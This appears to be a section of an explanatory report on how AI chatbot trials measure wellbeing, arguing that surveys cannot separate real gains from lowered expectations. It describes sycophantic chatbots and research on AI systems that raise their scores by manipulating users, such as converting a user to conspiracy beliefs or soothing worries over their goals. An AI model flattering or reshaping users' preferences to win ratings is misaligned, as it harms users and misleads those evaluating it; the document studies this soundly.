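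This broadly supports the British result, since better ratings again came without better wellbeing. It also suggests that a general wellbeing scale can miss a change that a narrower question about social life would show. The difference in social satisfaction needs confirmation because the measure was exploratory and, with about 340 people per group, 0.20 SD is close to the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect. The comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so it can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral version raised it.

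The two trials differ on whether the ratings correct themselves over time. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions. In the American trial, people felt more understood over time, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic version, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. A developer who waited three weeks in that trial would have seen no sign that flattery was losing its appeal.

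Asking about helpfulness would not have exposed the flattery either, although it did show the limits of warmth. A more specific question might work better. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people had one conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.73 SD higher on making people feel valued, but not significantly higher on practical advice and new perspectives.

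### Five days of personalized advice

The Google DeepMind study tested whether a chatbot has stronger effects when it has personal information about its user. Akbulut and colleagues gave one group a chatbot with summaries of earlier conversations and another a chatbot with a profile based on a long questionnaire. A third group's chatbot had no personal information. All three groups felt closer to their chatbot and found it more useful as the days went on, and personalization made no significant difference to either. In the British trial, memory of earlier conversations also had no effect on ratings or health.

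The first day was misleading here too, but in the opposite direction, so a developer who relied on it would have overestimated the questionnaire-based chatbot's disadvantage. After one session, people using that chatbot were 0.39 points less willing to take their chatbot's advice than people using the ordinary one. Willingness then rose faster in the questionnaire group, and by the fifth day the difference had roughly halved.

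The main results include no general wellbeing scale, so the study can't show whether closeness did people any good. One possible warning is that after five days, people with the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. But like the OpenAI and MIT trial, the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

### Comparing chatbots with no chatbot

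Comparing warm and cold chatbots can't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports some favorable evidence from experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, sometimes about as well as talking to a stranger. It also notes that in the Canadian experiment, where texting another student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, the students had briefly met their human partners in person beforehand, which may have given the human conversations an advantage.

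Americans who gave up AI assistants for two weeks in a trial by Zhao and colleagues became less lonely, which points the other way. Two weeks after people could use AI again, those who had given it up for longer also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, by 0.18 SD on each measure. Neither difference had been significant on the last day of the break. Many participants did not complete the later survey, so these results are less certain. But if effects like these take a month to emerge, a health questionnaire on the last day of a trial will miss them.

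## Why an independent survey cannot undo the system's influence on the respondent

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent a month with a warm chatbot came to see it as more of a friend. Suppose an outside institute had phoned the trial's participants six weeks after their last conversation, asked its own questions and kept the answers from every AI company. That survey would have been about as well insulated as a survey can be, but the chatbot's effect on how people saw it, and anything else it had changed in them, would still have been present when they answered.

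### The path that has to stay open

A diagram of a product's influence on a survey has four arrows: from the product to the person, from the person to the answer, from the answer back to the product (the feedback route), and from the product directly to the survey (the presentation route).

Insulation removes the feedback and presentation arrows, but the product can still affect a person's answers by affecting the person. That path has to remain because any benefit from the product reaches the answers through it. Removing it would limit the survey to people the product had never affected.

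The same path also carries changes in people's standards, beliefs and attachments. Let R be the effect of those changes on the answers, in SD, and T, as before, the real gain in wellbeing. Apart from random error, the gain on the insulated measure is then:

I = T + R

Outside interviewers and secret answers do nothing about R. A delay reduces it only if the change in the person wears off.

### Two worlds with the same data

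In a hypothetical survey, people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average is 7.0 and the standard deviation is 2 points. Researchers give a companion app to a randomly chosen half of the participants for a year.

In one world, the app improves its users' lives by 0.10 SD, perhaps because they sleep better and argue less. In the other, their lives stay the same, but the app persuades them to expect less from life, so they rate it higher. In both worlds, an outside institute finds an average rating of 7.2 among users and 7.0 among everyone else. Other combinations of real change and changed expectations could produce the same averages.

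| What the app does | Real change (T) | Change in answering (R) | Survey result (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves lives | +0.10 SD | 0 | +0.10 SD |
| Lowers expectations | 0 | +0.10 SD | +0.10 SD |
| Harms people and lowers expectations | −0.10 SD | +0.20 SD | +0.10 SD |
| Improves lives and raises expectations | +0.10 SD | −0.10 SD | 0 |

Random assignment shows that the app caused the difference in answers, but it can't distinguish between the first three rows, because the app causes the difference in all of them. Increasing the sample from 6,300 to 630,000 answers per group would narrow the 95 percent confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.135 SD down to 0.097 to 0.103 SD. The institute would then know the sum of T and R very precisely, but it still wouldn't know either one. Surveying people before they got the app wouldn't separate T and R either, because they would have answered that survey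 with their old expectations.

As the last row shows, a survey can understate a benefit as well as overstate it. A good therapist may teach people to stop putting up with a bad situation, and a satisfaction survey could miss that benefit entirely.

The survey cannot distinguish the first two worlds, because both would produce exactly the same data. Any reason to favor one has to come from somewhere else, such as a different kind of question or knowledge of how the company built the app.

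In the three-week trial by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a flattering chatbot reported lower social satisfaction. Here too, the score can't show whether their conversations with friends got worse or the flattery made them expect more from perfectly good friends. Denton and colleagues suggest that an AI that rarely shows anger or disappointment may make people less tolerant of the emotional effort that human relationships require, which could explain the higher expectations.

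### Systems that score better by changing people

Some methods of building a product reward changes in the user. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news service whose software is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The software can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing users so they are easier to predict.

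The researchers built a simulation in which showing people an article always increased their interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw used the service more. In some runs, each recommender learned only from clicks. In others, a second procedure also compared 20 recommenders at regular intervals and replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. This selection produced accurate recommenders sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further.

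The researchers built the influence into the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how easily real people change. But it shows that selecting for a score can strengthen an influence nobody asked for. A company that runs A/B tests and keeps the winning versions selects in much the same way.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the AI does. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI can alter:

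Total score = R(θ₁, action 1) + R(θ₂, action 2) + …

In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such material and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a believer, and he scores every further one at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so an AI that maximizes Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him. If an outside institute then asked Bob what he thought of the AI, he would sincerely praise it.

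An AI that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because his first rating would be so low. But it would have other bad incentives, such as showing clickbait, which pleases people at once but loses their trust in the service later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing how far ahead a system plans can't reliably remove the incentive to influence people.

### Removing the incentive

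A company could leave its survey as it is and try to remove the system's incentive to change people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for anything "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and that a good outcome for it is hard to define. People's preferences are an obvious case, since few people would want an engineer to specify which preferences an AI should produce.

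The method scores each action as if the delicate part of the environment had stayed as it would have been under a harmless default. In a toy example, a software agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The method calculates the score as though the person were still on the path, so pushing earns nothing extra and the agent takes the long route.

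For a chatbot, this would mean scoring a conversation by the rating the user would have given if the chatbot had never changed them, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't generally identify such effects over more than one step, so a company would need a simulation or strong assumptions. It could also use a frozen model of the user's early preferences, but early preferences can mislead too, as people's first ratings of the warm chatbots did.

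Removing the incentive does not remove all influence either. When Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in the same news simulation, users' interests still changed, though more slowly and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted those interests a little. The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues think this might be true of political beliefs, which already withstand pressure from many directions, but it seems less certain for a lonely person's idea of friendship.

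Even a perfect version of this method would only make a product less likely to raise scores by lowering respondents' expectations, which is useful because the survey can't detect when that happens. It would not measure anyone's wellbeing.

### Whose verdict should count

Users whose expectations have fallen might insist that they are better off. They sincerely report being more satisfied with life, and on some theories wellbeing is nothing more than life satisfaction.

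Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) explains why such answers are a poor guide. A fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm. But the fox stopped wanting them because it couldn't have them, so its preference can hardly justify keeping them from it. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty, writing that people who are hungry, homeless and ill can still be happy if they have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies", as Ingrid Robeyns reports in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. A user who expects less because of an app is in a similar position, except that a company may profit from the change.

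It is easy to see adaptive preferences where there are none. The philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, resulted from bad conditions, and would not have formed under good ones. Khader warns against mistaking practical obstacles for psychological ones. A housebound user who spends every evening with a chatbot may want company as much as anyone but have no other way to get it.

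If a person's later self is an unreliable judge, a company might consult the earlier self instead. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her later satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

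The earlier Alice seems the better judge. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who comes to a therapy chatbot with unhealthy ways of thinking that he endorses. A chatbot that served the preferences he arrived with would encourage them. They compared eight possible goals for an AI and found a weakness in each:

| Whose preferences the AI serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
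| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in preferences the person would outgrow |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| The person now, with no thought for the future | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
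| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person, all of whom must prefer the AI to its absence | Often permits nothing but inaction |

A delayed follow-up records the person's view at the end, so a company that trained on the answers would have a reason to produce people who look back contentedly, however they came to feel that way.

Governments face a version of this choice when they "nudge" people, for instance by making one option the default. A common test is whether people end up better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses the objection that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) adds that the test may not give a single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever option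 they chose.

In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew approaches personal decisions by treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. On this view, someone deciding whether to adopt a child should consider the values of the parent they would become, even if they don't much want a child now. Suppose an app user's earlier self would rate the app's effect at −0.20 SD and the later self rates it at +0.30 SD. Equal weights give +0.05 SD, but giving the earlier self 70 percent of the weight gives −0.05 SD. Pettigrew accepts that his argument doesn't settle the exact weights. That may be fine for people making their own decisions, but a company would be setting the weights for its users while also influencing what their later selves think.

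The remaining candidate is the person the user would have become without the product. Members of a randomized holdout group can stand in for that person, and their judgment is a valuable check because the product has not influenced it. They can still be wrong, since people who have never had good therapy may not know how much it could help them.

The most cautious rule would be to claim a gain in wellbeing only when the earlier self, the later self and uninfluenced people all accept it. This seems right for a company that wants to advertise the gain, but it is too strict for launching products, because it would block changes that people learn to value only by living with them.

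### Ordinary influence and small effects

Friends, teachers and partners change people's standards too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can do this through many small steps, none transformative by itself. Krueger and colleagues don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. Influence is not wrong in itself, and is much of what people want from a tutor or therapist.

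Even an independent survey can't show whether people report more satisfaction because their lives improved or because their expectations fell. The same uncertainty arises when people report more satisfaction after getting married. It matters more for an optimized system because developers may test thousands of versions and keep the one with the highest ratings, which could be one that lowers people's expectations.

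A better objection is that the influence measured so far is modest. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with the warm chatbots raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no clear effect. But the benefits companies hope to detect are also modest. On the 0-to-10 question in the example, R reaches 0.10 SD if one user in five answers one point higher, which would exceed the whole improvement from leaving Facebook.

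The same trial is good evidence against the stronger claim that a likeable product lifts all of its users' answers, because beliefs about AI and attachment to the chatbot changed while the health scales stayed flat. People's reports of attachment were also consistent with what they did. Those who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot rated their sadness at the end of the week's conversations at an average of 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for those who did not.

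When a health score stays flat, a small harm and a small fall in expectations could have cancelled out, but the simpler explanation is that neither health nor expectations changed much. That explanation is less reassuring if the chatbot was trained on health scores for months than if nobody had trained it to raise them.

Answers to factual questions, such as the French experiment's question about dinners eaten alone, are also harder to sway. If satisfaction rises while people sleep, work and see friends as before, lower expectations become a more likely explanation.

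However, each fact covers only a small part of wellbeing. If a product raises wellbeing by 0.10 SD but sleep by only 0.03 SD, detecting the change in sleep would take about 17,400 answers per group, compared with 1,570 for the change in wellbeing. Facts can also miss what matters most, since someone may become much less afraid without doing anything differently.

### Partial remedies

Researchers can try to measure people's standards directly with anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the life of the same invented person as well as their own. If app users rate that person's life 0.2 points higher than the holdout group does, their standards have probably fallen, and researchers can subtract the difference. This would distinguish the two worlds in the example, but only if the app had changed how people judge others as much as how they judge themselves. An app that keeps telling its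 users how well they are doing could easily change only how they judge themselves.

Another approach is to have people write down, before anyone uses the product, what would count as a good year, such as seeing friends every week or finding a job. Researchers could later check what happened. Users may have good reasons to change their goals, so they should be free to revise the list. If the holdout group writes and revises lists too, researchers can see whether the product's users lower their goals more often. Researchers would still have to judge whether a user who dropped "see friends every week" had given up or found something better.

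People without the product can also act as judges. They could read plain accounts of how users and holdout members spent the past month, without knowing who had the app, and rate how well each person was doing. Their standards would not depend on the app, but they would have to rely on what users chose to report and might misread lives unlike their own. Judges whom no chatbot has influenced will also become harder to find as AI use spreads.

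Finally, a company can limit what it optimizes. It could train a chatbot on whether its answers are correct and its advice is sound, and keep reports of contentment or closeness out of both training and the choice between versions. The chatbot would still change people by accident, but the company would no longer be selecting the changes that make them give more favorable survey responses. It would also lose some real improvements, because people often report feeling better when something has helped them.
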